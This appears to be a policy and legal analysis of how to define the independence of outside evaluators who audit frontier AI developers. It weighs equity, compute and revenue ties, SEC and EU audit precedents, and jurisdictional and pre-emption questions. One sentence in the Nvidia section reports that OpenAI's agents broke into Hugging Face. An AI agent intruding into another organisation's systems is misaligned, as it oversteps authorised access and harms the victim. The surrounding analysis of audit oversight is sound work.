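In AMD's case, the customer may come to own part of its supplier. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy AMD chips drawing 6 gigawatts of power. In return AMD gave it warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the total at the time, at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it deploys more chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets.

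Each company therefore profits from the other's success. If a favourable evaluation lets OpenAI release a model sooner, OpenAI may need more chips, which brings AMD revenue and moves OpenAI closer to its next block of shares. A rule that covered only companies owning part of the developer would miss this, as would one that counted the developer's own holdings only at 20% or more. To cover cross-holdings, a rule would need to count equity in both directions and include warrants that the holder hasn't yet earned.

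### Four tests of which partners matter

Covering every supplier would sweep in thousands of companies, so a drafter needs some way to pick out the important ones. The candidates are:

- Equity: the partner owns more than 20% of the developer.
- Compute supplied: the partner provides at least 20% of the developer's computing power.
- Contracted revenue: the developer accounts for at least 10% of the revenue that the partner has under contract but hasn't yet earned.
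- Release decisions: the partner has a right to approve, delay or stop the release of a model.

The 20% threshold for equity follows accounting practice. The 10% threshold is the share of annual revenue at which US accounting rules require a company to disclose its reliance on one customer. The 20% threshold for computing power is only illustrative.

An equity test is harder to apply than it looks, because the result depends on which holdings count. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is 14.7% without its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and 23.8% with them. A cap on Amazon's ownership has kept some of the notes from converting, but Amazon can waive the cap, as Zinner notes, so it could choose to cross the 20% line. If only votes count, its stake is zero. Microsoft meets the test with its 25% stake in OpenAI, which it treats in its own accounts as giving it significant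 influence.

Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the filing gives no split between them, so outsiders can't work out exactly who supplies its computing power. Contract values are a rough substitute. Sean puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing and infrastructure at $895.4 billion, of which Google's minimum is 14%, Amazon's 12% and Microsoft's 5%. Anthropic also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on additional Google-designed chips from Google and other providers. If Google supplied all of them, its share would rise to about a quarter.

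PitchBook estimates OpenAI's infrastructure obligations at about $1.2 trillion, which would make Oracle's share 25%, Microsoft's 21% and Amazon's 12%. These percentages are based on contracts of different lengths, some of which the customer can cancel, so it may be unclear whether a partner near the threshold is covered.

The test can also count the same compute twice. SpaceXAI supplies Anthropic with capacity that runs on Nvidia chips, so a drafter could treat SpaceXAI, Nvidia or both as the supplier. If both count, the shares add up to more than 100%. Counting only SpaceXAI, as the data centre's operator, leaves out Nvidia, which makes the data centre's most important component.

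Contracted revenue measures how much the partner has at stake. Amazon's $110 billion minimum from Anthropic equals about 19% of the $578 billion customers had contracted to spend with its cloud business at the end of September 2026. The $138 billion from OpenAI would be another 24% if all of it were still outstanding. For Oracle, $300 billion would be 57% of the $523 billion in contracted revenue it reported at the end of November 2025.

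Microsoft doesn't publish OpenAI's share of its contracted commercial revenue, but other figures put a lower limit on it. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows that this revenue rose from $368 billion in June 2025 to $678 billion in June 2026. The investment newsletter techstock01 reports in *Microsoft* that the total grew by 25% excluding OpenAI. At that rate, even if OpenAI accounted for none of the 2025 total, other customers would account for at most $460 billion of the 2026 total, leaving at least $218 billion, or 32%, for OpenAI. But OpenAI supplied $24.1 billion of Microsoft's $331.8 billion revenue in the year to June 2026, about 7%. A 10% test would therefore exclude Microsoft if it used current revenue but include it if it used contracted revenue.

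A test based on release decisions would cover almost no compute suppliers or investors. Amazon, for example, has no vote, board seat or observer at Anthropic. Microsoft is the most likely exception, because in 2023 OpenAI described a joint safety board with Microsoft that approved either company's releases above a certain capability level. It is unclear whether that board kept its role under the companies' October 2025 agreement. A partner could also influence a release without any formal right, for instance by delivering computing capacity late.

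| Partner and developer | Equity above 20% | At least 20% of compute, by contract value | At least 10% of contracted revenue | Right over releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Yes | Probably, at 21% | Yes, at least 32% | Unclear |
| Oracle and OpenAI | No | Probably, at 25% | Probably, up to 57% | None known |
| Amazon and OpenAI | No | No, at 12% | Probably, up to 24% | None known |
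| AMD and OpenAI | No | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Only if its notes count | No, at 12% | Yes, at 19% | None known |
| Google and Anthropic | No | Not yet, at 14% | Unclear | None known |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | No | No, at 5% | No, at about 7% | None known |
| Nvidia and either developer | No | Depends on whether chips in other companies' data centres count | Unclear | None known |

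The tests differ most clearly on Oracle. It has no known stake in OpenAI, so an equity test would allow an evaluator wholly owned by Oracle to audit OpenAI, even though more than half of Oracle's contracted revenue may depend on OpenAI's future. If Amazon's notes didn't count, three of the four tests would not cover Amazon at Anthropic, even though it owns shares worth about $150 billion.

The tests disagree partly because some measure a partner's motive and others measure its power over the developer. Owning shares or expecting a lot of revenue gives a partner a reason to want a good result. A partner has power if it supplies a large share of the developer's computing or can stop a release. Motive matters more for independence, because a partner can punish an evaluator for an unfavourable report without having any power over the developer. Power becomes relevant when the evaluator has to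 judge how the partner used it, for example if Microsoft had approved a release that later caused harm.

The equity test should therefore count economic interest, not votes. A 20% threshold is also too high. Kedia and colleagues found that Moody's favoured companies that made up at least 0.25% of a major shareholder's portfolio. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth about 5% of Amazon's market value, and Google's is worth about 4% of Alphabet's. The comparison is loose because Moody's major shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis, were investors and Amazon mostly isn't, but these stakes are large enough to matter to their owners.

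Another difficulty with measuring a stake against its owner's size is that the result changes with share prices. Within the price range that Anthropic first offered investors, $70 to $78 a share, Amazon's stake was worth between 4.8% and 5.4% of Amazon. With a 5% threshold, a rise of a few dollars in the share price could have disqualified an evaluator overnight. A rule with a numerical threshold should specify when stakes are measured, perhaps on a fixed date each year.

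### Companies in a client's value chain

IESBA has already written rules for companies that matter to an assurance engagement but are outside the client's control. Its ethics standards for sustainability assurance, issued in January 2025, apply to practitioners who check reports on matters such as greenhouse gas emissions. A manufacturer's report may include emissions from its suppliers and customers, which IESBA calls the value chain. The manufacturer doesn't control these companies, and there may be thousands of them.

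IESBA didn't treat the whole value chain as part of the client. If a practitioner carries out assurance work at a company in the chain, such as measuring emissions at a supplier's factory, it needs to be independent of that company too. Otherwise, it has to consider a tie to the company only if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the tie threatens its independence. IESBA delayed the provisions on assurance work in the value chain until 2028, later than the rest of the standards.

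This approach suits an audit of model security. An evaluator checking whether Anthropic's weights are hard to steal might need to inspect Amazon's controls at the Rainier campus. If the evaluator had helped Amazon design those controls, it would be reviewing its own work. The function test for companies inside the group could therefore also apply to outside suppliers.

The sustainability standards are less helpful for identifying financial motives. They focus on whose information the practitioner is checking, but a supplier can have a large financial stake in an evaluation that never examines its work. Oracle, for example, might store no weights and still want OpenAI to pass. The practitioner would then have to rely on the looser test of what it knows or has reason to believe, which two honest evaluators could apply differently.

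### The SEC's loan rule

A fixed percentage avoids such differences but can go badly wrong, as the SEC's former rule on loans shows. Under that rule, an audit firm lost its independence if it had borrowed from anyone who owned more than 10% of an audit client's shares. The reasoning was sound, since a lender with a large stake in the client might put pressure on the auditor.

In practice the rule disqualified auditors over ties that could hardly have influenced them. It counted owners of record as well as beneficial owners, who profit from the shares. A bank that held shares for its brokerage customers could therefore cross the 10% threshold without investing any of its own money. For an investment fund, the "audit client" also included the other funds in the same family. If a bank held 11% of one small fund for its customers, an audit firm that had borrowed from the bank could lose its independence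 from every fund in the family.

Large audit firms borrow from large banks, and large banks hold shares for millions of customers, so breaches were common. In June 2016 the SEC's staff told the fund manager Fidelity in a letter that they would not recommend enforcement over certain breaches if, among other conditions, the auditor had concluded that it was still objective. This relief was meant to be temporary, but the staff later extended it. In 2019 the SEC amended the rule to replace the 10% threshold with a test of significant influence, count only beneficial owners that the auditor knew about or could discover through reasonable inquiry, and stop treating other funds in the same family as part of the client for this purpose.

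Independence rules can still use percentages, because most of the harm came from what the SEC counted. A 10% line limited to beneficial owners of the one fund under audit would have caught far fewer harmless loans. The significant-influence test also has a drawback, because someone must now judge how much influence a shareholder has. At Anthropic, that person would probably conclude that Amazon's non-voting shares give it little.

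An AI rule could repeat the SEC's mistake if it covered every investor with more than 10% of a developer, along with that investor's affiliates. At Anthropic, such a rule would cover Amazon and also Whole Foods, the grocery chain Amazon owns. An evaluator whose parent company supplied refrigerators to Whole Foods would then have a tie to a covered entity. A rule that covers an outside partner should therefore count ties to the partner and to the parts of its business that deal with the developer. It should count ties to distant subsidiaries only if they are material to the evaluator.

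### Exclusion or disclosure

The strictest option would disqualify any evaluator with a tie to any compute partner. Taken literally, this would leave almost no evaluators, because testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing and nearly every evaluator rents it from a major cloud. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all supply Anthropic, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all supply OpenAI. An evaluator that bought its own machines instead would probably be buying Nvidia's chips.

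An exemption for ordinary purchases, like the SEC's, removes most of this objection, because an evaluator that pays market prices can usually switch to another cloud provider. The exemption shouldn't cover donated computing, which the donor can withdraw.

Full exclusion would still shut out large firms that sell services to cloud providers or work with them. Anthropic has chosen to embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards. Accenture also controls Avanade, a consultancy it founded with Microsoft, and Microsoft is one of Anthropic's suppliers and shareholders. The alternatives are a handful of small organisations, such as METR, which CNBC reports has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Under the EU Code of Practice, an exclusion that is too broad could result in no outside evaluation at all.

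Requiring only disclosure would keep all these evaluators available. It takes little effort, and it suits remote ties that a drafter can't list in advance. But it leaves readers to decide how far to discount a report, and few of them could say how much an evaluator's contract with Oracle should reduce their trust in its findings about OpenAI. Disclosure is also inadequate for the closest ties. If Amazon owned an evaluator, readers wouldn't regard its audit of Anthropic as independent just because the report disclosed the ownership.

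The better option is to exclude evaluators tied to a decisive partner and require disclosure of ties to the others. A partner could count as decisive if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It has an economic interest of at least 10% in the developer, including notes and warrants.
- The developer accounts for at least 10% of its contracted revenue.
- It has a right to approve, delay or stop releases.

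On the late-2026 figures, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon would be decisive for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google would be decisive for Anthropic. Because Microsoft would not be decisive for Anthropic, Accenture could evaluate Anthropic if it disclosed Avanade, its venture with Microsoft. To evaluate OpenAI, Accenture would have to show that Avanade wasn't material to it. An evaluator whose only tie to Amazon was renting its servers could evaluate either developer.

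The exclusion should apply to an evaluator that a decisive partner wholly or partly owns, or that gets a material share of its income from that partner. In the hypothetical case, the cloud company's 25% stake makes it a decisive partner, and the evaluator would have to pay for its computing or find it elsewhere.

The 10% figure is a judgement, and another drafter could defend 5% or 15%. Evaluators can't see most of the contracts on which the revenue condition depends, but the developer and its partners can. The developer should therefore have to name its decisive partners once a year and give the regulator the figures. Naming too few would then be a false statement to a regulator, which is more serious than an evaluator guessing wrong.

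### Nvidia's several roles

Nvidia is the hardest company to classify. Both developers use its chips, partly through cloud companies that own the machines, and Nvidia has invested in both developers. Its stakes are below 10%, and its contracted revenue from each developer is unclear, so it might not count as decisive for either under the three conditions.

Nvidia's main interest is also in the industry as a whole. An unfavourable report on OpenAI might not hurt Nvidia if customers moved to Anthropic and Anthropic bought more chips. It would be much worse for Nvidia if a finding led governments to slow the training of all frontier models. An evaluator that depended on Nvidia might therefore report frankly that one developer was less safe than another, but hesitate to conclude that nobody could yet train frontier models safely. A test applied to one developer at a time is poorly suited to a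 partner like this.

Nvidia also helps decide what counts as a proper evaluation. The National Law Review lists it among the signatories of the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for an independent external auditor but sets no standard of independence. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to CNBC, the developers and the infrastructure companies that profit from them are writing the rules, and critics compare this to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. The comparison is a little unfair because the accord is voluntary and leaves governments free to legislate, but a chip supplier with shares in two of the developers shouldn't help decide whether ties to chip suppliers count against an evaluator's independence.

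The Next Web reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that Nvidia agreed to the purchase in September 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. After the purchase, an investigator of a similar attack would be examining a developer that Nvidia partly owned and a victim that it wholly owned. Nvidia might want the investigator to play down OpenAI's failures or to emphasise them. Many AI researchers also use Hugging Face to share models and test data, so an evaluator could acquire a tie to Nvidia without dealing with its chip business.

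A general standard like the SEC's reasonable-investor test would handle these cases better than a lower percentage threshold, which would also cover many ordinary financial investors. An evaluator that Nvidia owned or largely funded would fail this test for both OpenAI and Anthropic, while one that downloaded a public dataset from Hugging Face would pass.

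## Choosing between a worldwide rule and a rule for one jurisdiction

A drafter whose rule covers a developer's whole corporate group must also decide whether each company's location matters. A US developer might sell to Europeans through an Irish subsidiary, employ researchers through a British one and run the same model for everyone. The rule could count an evaluator's ties to all these companies or only to those in the United States.

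### Four designs

A territorial rule counts only ties to companies or services within one jurisdiction, so the drafter must define "within". A rule limited to companies in Illinois would cover almost no developers, because most large American developers are incorporated in Delaware and based in California. A realistic Illinois rule would cover companies in the United States. A test based on incorporation is easy to apply, but a group can avoid it by forming a company abroad and signing the evaluator's contract through that company.

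A group-wide rule counts ties to every company in the group, wherever the company is located. Unless the rule makes an exception for ties the evaluator doesn't know about, an evaluator could break it through a contract it had no way of discovering.

The third design covers the same companies but counts a tie only if the evaluator knows of it or has reason to know. "Reason to know" has to include whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed, because otherwise evaluators would have an incentive not to ask. The SEC's amended loan rule uses a similar test.

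Under the fourth design, the rule is strict at home, and the evaluator assesses ties abroad case by case. The European Union chose this design for financial auditors.

### Article 5 of the EU's audit regulation

*Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) governs financial audits of "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Article 5 lists services that could compromise an audit, including tax advice, payroll, bookkeeping, valuations and the design of internal controls over financial information.

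The first part of the Article bans outright the auditor and every member of its network from providing a listed service, directly or indirectly, to the client, its parent or its controlled companies "within the Union". A network is a set of firms that cooperate and share, for example, ownership, profits or a brand. The ban runs from the start of the period under audit until the auditor issues its report, but it starts a financial year earlier for the design of internal controls. The Regulation as first published attached the extra year to legal services, and a correction reproduced in the European Parliament's *Statutory audit of public-interest entities* (2014) moved it to internal controls. The corrected version makes more sense, because the extra year reduces the risk of self-review.

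The second part, Article 5(5), deals with companies that the client controls but that are incorporated outside the EU. If another member of the auditor's network sells a listed service to one of them, the auditor must assess whether its own independence would suffer. The Regulation settles much of that assessment in advance:

- Bookkeeping, designing financial controls and taking part in the client's decisions always compromise independence, and no safeguard can cure the problem.
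- The other listed services, such as payroll and tax advice, also count as a threat, but the auditor may apply safeguards. It can continue only if it can justify the view that the service doesn't affect its judgement or its report.

For example, a French firm in the auditor's network may not run the payroll of the client's French subsidiary, but the network's Brazilian firm may do so for the client's Brazilian subsidiary if the safeguards are good enough. Neither firm may keep either subsidiary's books.

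This is a sensible compromise, but a drafter shouldn't copy the wording. Article 5(5) covers only services from other members of the auditor's network. Services the auditor itself sells to a company outside the EU fall under a more general duty to assess threats. Article 5(5) also omits foreign parents. In the ban, the words "within the Union" might limit only the client's controlled companies, or they might limit its parent too, and the recitals repeat the phrase without clarifying it. If the words also limit the parent, an American parent falls outside both the ban and the case-by-case assessment. Neither part mentions sister companies.

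The Regulation also doesn't limit all of its rules by territory. Under Article 4, an auditor that has sold permitted services to a client's group for three years in a row may earn no more from those services than 70% of its average audit fees from that group. The cap's wording has no territorial limit. If the audits brought in €1 million a year, the auditor could earn at most €700,000 from other services, and on a literal reading its own sales to the Brazilian subsidiary would count towards that limit.

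The rule varies even within the EU. Member states may add to the list of prohibited services, and may permit certain tax and valuation work if it has little or no effect on the accounts. FEE, a European accountants' federation, warned in *Provision of Non-Audit-Services to Public Interest Entity Statutory Audit Clients* (2014) that the many options might make it harder to apply the rule consistently. An auditor therefore needs to know which EU country a subsidiary is in.

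### The American and British alternatives

The SEC's rule has no separate regime for foreign companies. Its definition of an affiliate doesn't mention location, and its definition of an accounting firm includes the firm's associated entities outside the United States. If a Brazilian firm associated with the auditor keeps the books of a client's Brazilian subsidiary, the SEC treats the work much as it would if both were in the United States.

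The SEC makes exceptions on grounds other than location. Some affiliates count only if they are large enough, and several of the bans on services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems, don't apply if it is reasonable to conclude that the results won't be subject to audit procedures. The second test is a better way to exclude harmless work than a border, because it depends on whether the auditor would be reviewing its own group's work.

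The UK inherited Article 5 but changed where it applies. *The Statutory Auditors and Third Country Auditors (Amendment) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) removed the words "within the Union" and limited the ban on serving parent companies to those formed in the UK. The amendments also removed Article 5(5), as the British version of *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) shows. Since the end of 2020, the ban has therefore covered subsidiaries anywhere in the world but no foreign parents. The UK regulator's ethical standard has the same reach, according to *FRC ES 2019 key changes*, a summary by the accountants' institute ICAEW, and it permits only a short list of services.

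This design may treat parents differently because a client can order its subsidiaries not to hire the auditor's network but can't give orders to its parent. For AI audits, though, the result would be perverse. If the UK used this design and the developer under audit were Google DeepMind's British company, the auditor's ties to that company's parents, Google and Alphabet, wouldn't count.

### An Irish contract under each design

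Suppose an evaluator audits a US developer's compliance with the Illinois Act. The evaluator has a sister firm, owned by the same parent, which is building safety tooling for the developer's Irish subsidiary. The tool is a filter that blocks requests for help with making weapons. Suppose also that the rule covers the evaluator's whole group, so the sister firm's contracts count as the evaluator's own. (As the Act now stands, the contract probably isn't a "financial interest" in the developer at all.)

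A territorial rule limited to companies in the United States would allow the audit, even if the developer later installed the same filter on its American service and the evaluator had to judge whether its sister company's product works. A territorial rule based on where people use a service would cover the later installation, but not the original contract.

A group-wide rule disqualifies the evaluator. Without an exemption for small or ordinary dealings, it would also disqualify an evaluator whose sister firm had sold the Irish office a €500 training course.

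If the rule depends on knowledge, the result depends more on the facts. The common parent could probably produce a list of its firms' clients in a day, so the evaluator has reason to know about the filter even if nobody has mentioned it. If the sister firm had instead worked through an intermediary that concealed the customer's name, the evaluator would not break the rule until it learned, or had reason to suspect, who the customer was.

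The fourth design needs its own list of services for AI, because the EU's list concerns financial information. Building safety tooling resembles designing a client's financial controls. The EU treats that work as a threat to independence that no safeguard can fix, even when it is done abroad, so the same approach would disqualify the evaluator. If the sister firm ran the Irish subsidiary's payroll instead, the evaluator could continue with safeguards.

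| Design | Safety filter, contract known | Payroll service, contract known | Safety filter, contract impossible to discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Group-wide | Barred | Barred unless exempt | Barred |
| Group-wide, limited by knowledge | Barred | Barred unless exempt | No breach until the evaluator has reason to know |
| Strict at home, assessed abroad | Barred | Allowed with safeguards | Barred, though the evaluator can't make the assessment |

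Three of the designs treat the known contract, the one most likely to distort the audit, the same way. Choosing among those three therefore matters less than deciding whether to have a territorial rule.

### Arguments about worldwide reach

Debates about AI audits have mostly been about which government should make the rules. They have seldom covered whether an evaluator's foreign ties should count when judging its independence, so several of the arguments below come from financial auditing.

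One of these is that a group can route payments through any of its companies. A developer that wanted to reward a lenient evaluator could have its Irish subsidiary buy something from the evaluator's sister firm. A territorial rule with a ban on "indirect" ties, like the one in Article 5, might catch deliberate routing, but the regulator would have to show that the Irish contract was really a payment from the developer. Even an honest contract can make an evaluator as reluctant to offend the group as a disguised payment would.

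A second argument for worldwide reach is that the same model often serves every market. Brundage and colleagues come closest to making this argument for AI when they warn that an auditor who studies one part of an organisation in isolation may draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. Their warning is about what an audit should cover rather than which ties should disqualify the auditor, but if an evaluator inspects systems in Dublin, it would be odd to ignore its contracts there. The best reply is that developers can use different safeguards in different countries. If the Irish filter runs only for European customers, it may have no bearing on the Illinois audit. An exception like the SEC's, for work that won't be subject to the audit, would then remove the concern about self-review but not the concern about money.

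Cost is the most familiar objection. Accounting firms complained to the SEC about the work of tracking affiliates, and some of that complaint applies to AI evaluators. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a related argument about AI laws from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. He warned that inconsistent state requirements could be particularly expensive for smaller businesses. A worldwide definition shared by several states would partly answer that objection, because an evaluator could check one list of companies once instead of working out which companies count as "within" each state or country. The developer should already have most of that list, because its affiliates' revenue counts toward whether it needs an audit under the Illinois Act.

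A worldwide rule can exclude ties too remote to influence anyone by exempting ordinary purchases and immaterial sums. This answers another objection taken from financial auditing, where the SEC's old loan rule caught such ties. Limiting the rule to one jurisdiction is a poor way to exclude them, because a €5 million contract in Dublin is more likely to affect an evaluator's judgement than a €500 one in Chicago. A knowledge test also protects evaluators from breaching the rule through ties they couldn't have found.

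The shortage of evaluators is a more serious objection to a worldwide rule. Brundage and colleagues say that the number of audit providers must grow quickly without losing quality. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse, warns that a federal bill would create a bottleneck by making the largest developers rely on a few licensed assessors. Neither source proposes ignoring foreign ties as a remedy. A territorial rule would mainly help large accounting and consulting networks, which have the most foreign clients.

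There are other ways to relieve a shortage. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form consortia or hire subcontractors when they lack expertise. The EU Regulation lets member states allow the authorities to exempt an auditor from the 70% fee cap in exceptional cases, for no more than two financial years. An AI regulator could likewise grant a published, temporary exemption when no evaluator without ties can do the work. The public would then know about the compromise, whereas a foreign tie might never come to light under a territorial rule.

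The last objection is that Illinois shouldn't tell an Irish company whom it may hire. The recitals to the EU Regulation endorse home-country oversight among member states, and an opponent of a worldwide AI rule could extend that principle to other countries. Under a worldwide independence rule, the Irish subsidiary may still hire the auditor's sister firm, but the developer must then find a different auditor for Illinois. The group may tell the subsidiary to choose another supplier to avoid this, so the rule can still affect hiring in Ireland. The objection is stronger when a regulator demands documents from abroad, since secrecy, privacy or employment law may prevent a company from handing them over.

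These arguments favour the third design, with two conditions. The evaluator should be required to ask both its own group and the developer about ties, and it should be disqualified if its group worked on the safeguards under audit, wherever that work took place. The fourth design is a reasonable alternative for a legislature worried about the supply of evaluators, if it covers foreign parents and sister companies. A purely territorial rule is too easy to avoid, and it ignores ties because of their location, which has little to do with how much they influence the evaluator.

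### What a US state may lawfully reach

Illinois must first have authority over the developer. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Illinois Act sets no minimum level of activity in the state for developers. New York's equivalent law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The Illinois Act uses similar wording only for the disclosure statement that large developers must file.

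Illinois courts presume that a statute has no effect outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to, as the Illinois Supreme Court explained in *Avery v. State Farm* (2005). They would probably apply the audit requirement to a developer that offers its model to people in Illinois, but not to one that does no business there. The federal Due Process Clause also requires some connection between the state and the company it regulates. A legislature that wants to count foreign ties should say so explicitly, for instance by adding "wherever located" after "affiliate".

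A developer might still argue that such a rule violates the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states and with other countries. Courts read the clause as also barring states from discriminating against or excessively burdening that trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose breeding conditions didn't meet its standards, including minimum space for sows. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, so the ban mostly affected farmers there. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. All nine justices of the US Supreme Court rejected that as a general rule. The producers had conceded that California treated its own farmers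 the same way, and the Commerce Clause mainly prevents discrimination against outsiders.

The producers also argued that the burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed any benefit to California. They lost that argument by five votes to four, and the five disagreed about why. Most of the justices were willing to keep weighing burdens against benefits, so a developer could make the same argument against Illinois. It would have to show that the cost of finding an auditor without foreign ties clearly exceeded the benefit of a more trustworthy audit to people in Illinois. That seems hard to show, particularly if the rule exempts trivial ties.

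The Illinois rule would work much like the pork law. It would set a condition for companies doing business in the state and treat a contract in Dublin like one in Chicago. A rule that barred evaluators with ties in other states but allowed the same ties in Illinois would be much easier to challenge.

In *Ross*, the Court distinguished the law it upheld from laws that directly regulate transactions between outsiders with no connection to the state. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), it struck down one such law, an Illinois statute on company takeovers that could apply even if none of the target's shareholders lived in Illinois. The legislature should therefore regulate the developer's choice of auditor rather than prohibit the Irish subsidiary from buying the filter.

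*Ross* also concerned trade between states rather than foreign trade. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Court held that a Californian tax on Japanese shipping containers prevented the federal government from speaking with one voice on foreign trade. A neutral rule about auditors is unlikely to cause that problem, but one aimed at ties to a particular country might.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

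Congress can override, or pre-empt, a state law even if the state had the authority to pass it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not pre-empted the frontier AI laws of Illinois, California or New York. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

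The executive branch then tried other ways to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld certain federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a statement that federal rules already pre-empt conflicting laws like Colorado's AI Act. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to pre-empt state laws. He is right that the order doesn't repeal any state law by itself, since the Justice Department would have to persuade a court. The department sued over Colorado's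 Act, but the state replaced the Act before any court ruled.

The bill most relevant to evaluators is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. Obernolte's office defends this as a way to create a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The governor of Illinois signed the state's frontier safety law 17 days before the bill was introduced, so Illinois could argue that its audit requirement isn't "new". Trahan's office evidently expected otherwise, because it said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

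The November elections changed the bill's prospects. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one ("floor preemption"). The full text was still unavailable at the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

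State officials disagree about how to divide power with the federal government. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes broad pre-emption but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The National Governors Association similarly wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks and states to govern how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. As stated, both positions would leave the subject of the Illinois audits to Congress. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, so Illinois developers should prepare for audits in 2028.

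A federal floor would create a new problem for independence rules, because it can be unclear which of two rules is more protective. Suppose a federal law barred all ties to a developer's American affiliates, known or unknown, and Illinois barred only known ties, but to affiliates anywhere. The Illinois rule would be stricter about a known tie to an Irish affiliate, while the federal rule would be stricter about an unknown tie to a Texas affiliate. A state could avoid the dispute by adopting the full federal rule and also barring ties to foreign affiliates.

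Illinois has also planned for a federal audit law that leaves its own in force. Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's Act requires the state's emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet certain conditions, including that their independent audit requirements be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those in Illinois. A developer could then declare that it will comply with the federal rules instead, and breaking them would violate the Illinois Act. The agency would have to decide whether a federal rule that ignored foreign affiliates was equivalent. It would have little reason to say no, since the Illinois independence clause doesn't mention affiliates either. If the legislature wants foreign ties to count under a future federal system, it should amend its own clause first.

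## Applying one rule under several legal systems

A rule that specifies which companies it covers and how far abroad it reaches can still be hard to apply in other legal systems, for two reasons. Legislatures define independence differently, so an evaluator can meet one definition and fail another. Some laws also stop an evaluator or regulator from finding out about a tie in another country, even when everyone agrees it would matter. Better drafting can solve most of the first problem, but solving the second often requires another government's consent.

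Large developers can't easily avoid overlapping laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. Any model above the Illinois threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations also exceeds the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Only a handful of models had passed the Illinois threshold by mid-2026, but analysts cited in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

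### One evaluator under three regimes

Suppose a developer offers its model in Illinois, California and the EU and has signed the EU Code of Practice. It wants one evaluator to carry out its annual Illinois audit, an audit of its controls under Californian law and the external model evaluation that the Code calls for. The evaluator has three ties:

- It owns $2,000 of shares in the developer.
- It earns half its revenue by running office software for the developer's Irish subsidiary.
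- Its lead auditor left the developer's safety team eight months ago. She kept no shares.

| Tie | Illinois | California, general route | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 of shares | Disqualifies the evaluator | Probably allowed | Allowed, subject to a conflict-of-interest policy |
| Half of revenue from the Irish subsidiary | Probably allowed | Probably disqualifies the evaluator | Disqualifies the evaluator |
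| Lead auditor's recent job | Allowed, but the audit report must describe any conflict | Someone else must do her work | Probably allowed |

The evaluator fails under all three regimes, though not for the same reasons. If it sells the shares, it probably qualifies in Illinois while still failing in California and under the Code. If it keeps the shares and gives up the Irish contract, it qualifies under the Code and fails in Illinois. It would probably also qualify in California if it then removed the lead auditor from the audit.

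The answer can also differ under California's separate route for accountants, because any direct shareholding in a client disqualifies an audit firm under their professional code. An accounting firm with $2,000 of shares would therefore fail, while a specialist evaluator with the same holding would probably pass. An evaluator that calls itself "independent" tells readers little unless it also names the definition it used.

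### Combining the bans and the duties

The simplest response is to follow the bans in all three regimes at once. The evaluator would own no shares in the developer, earn no large part of its income from the developer's group and keep the developer's recent employees off the team. This works because no regime requires what another forbids. But the combined rule is stricter than any single regime, so the developer has to assemble it from all three, and fewer evaluators will meet it.

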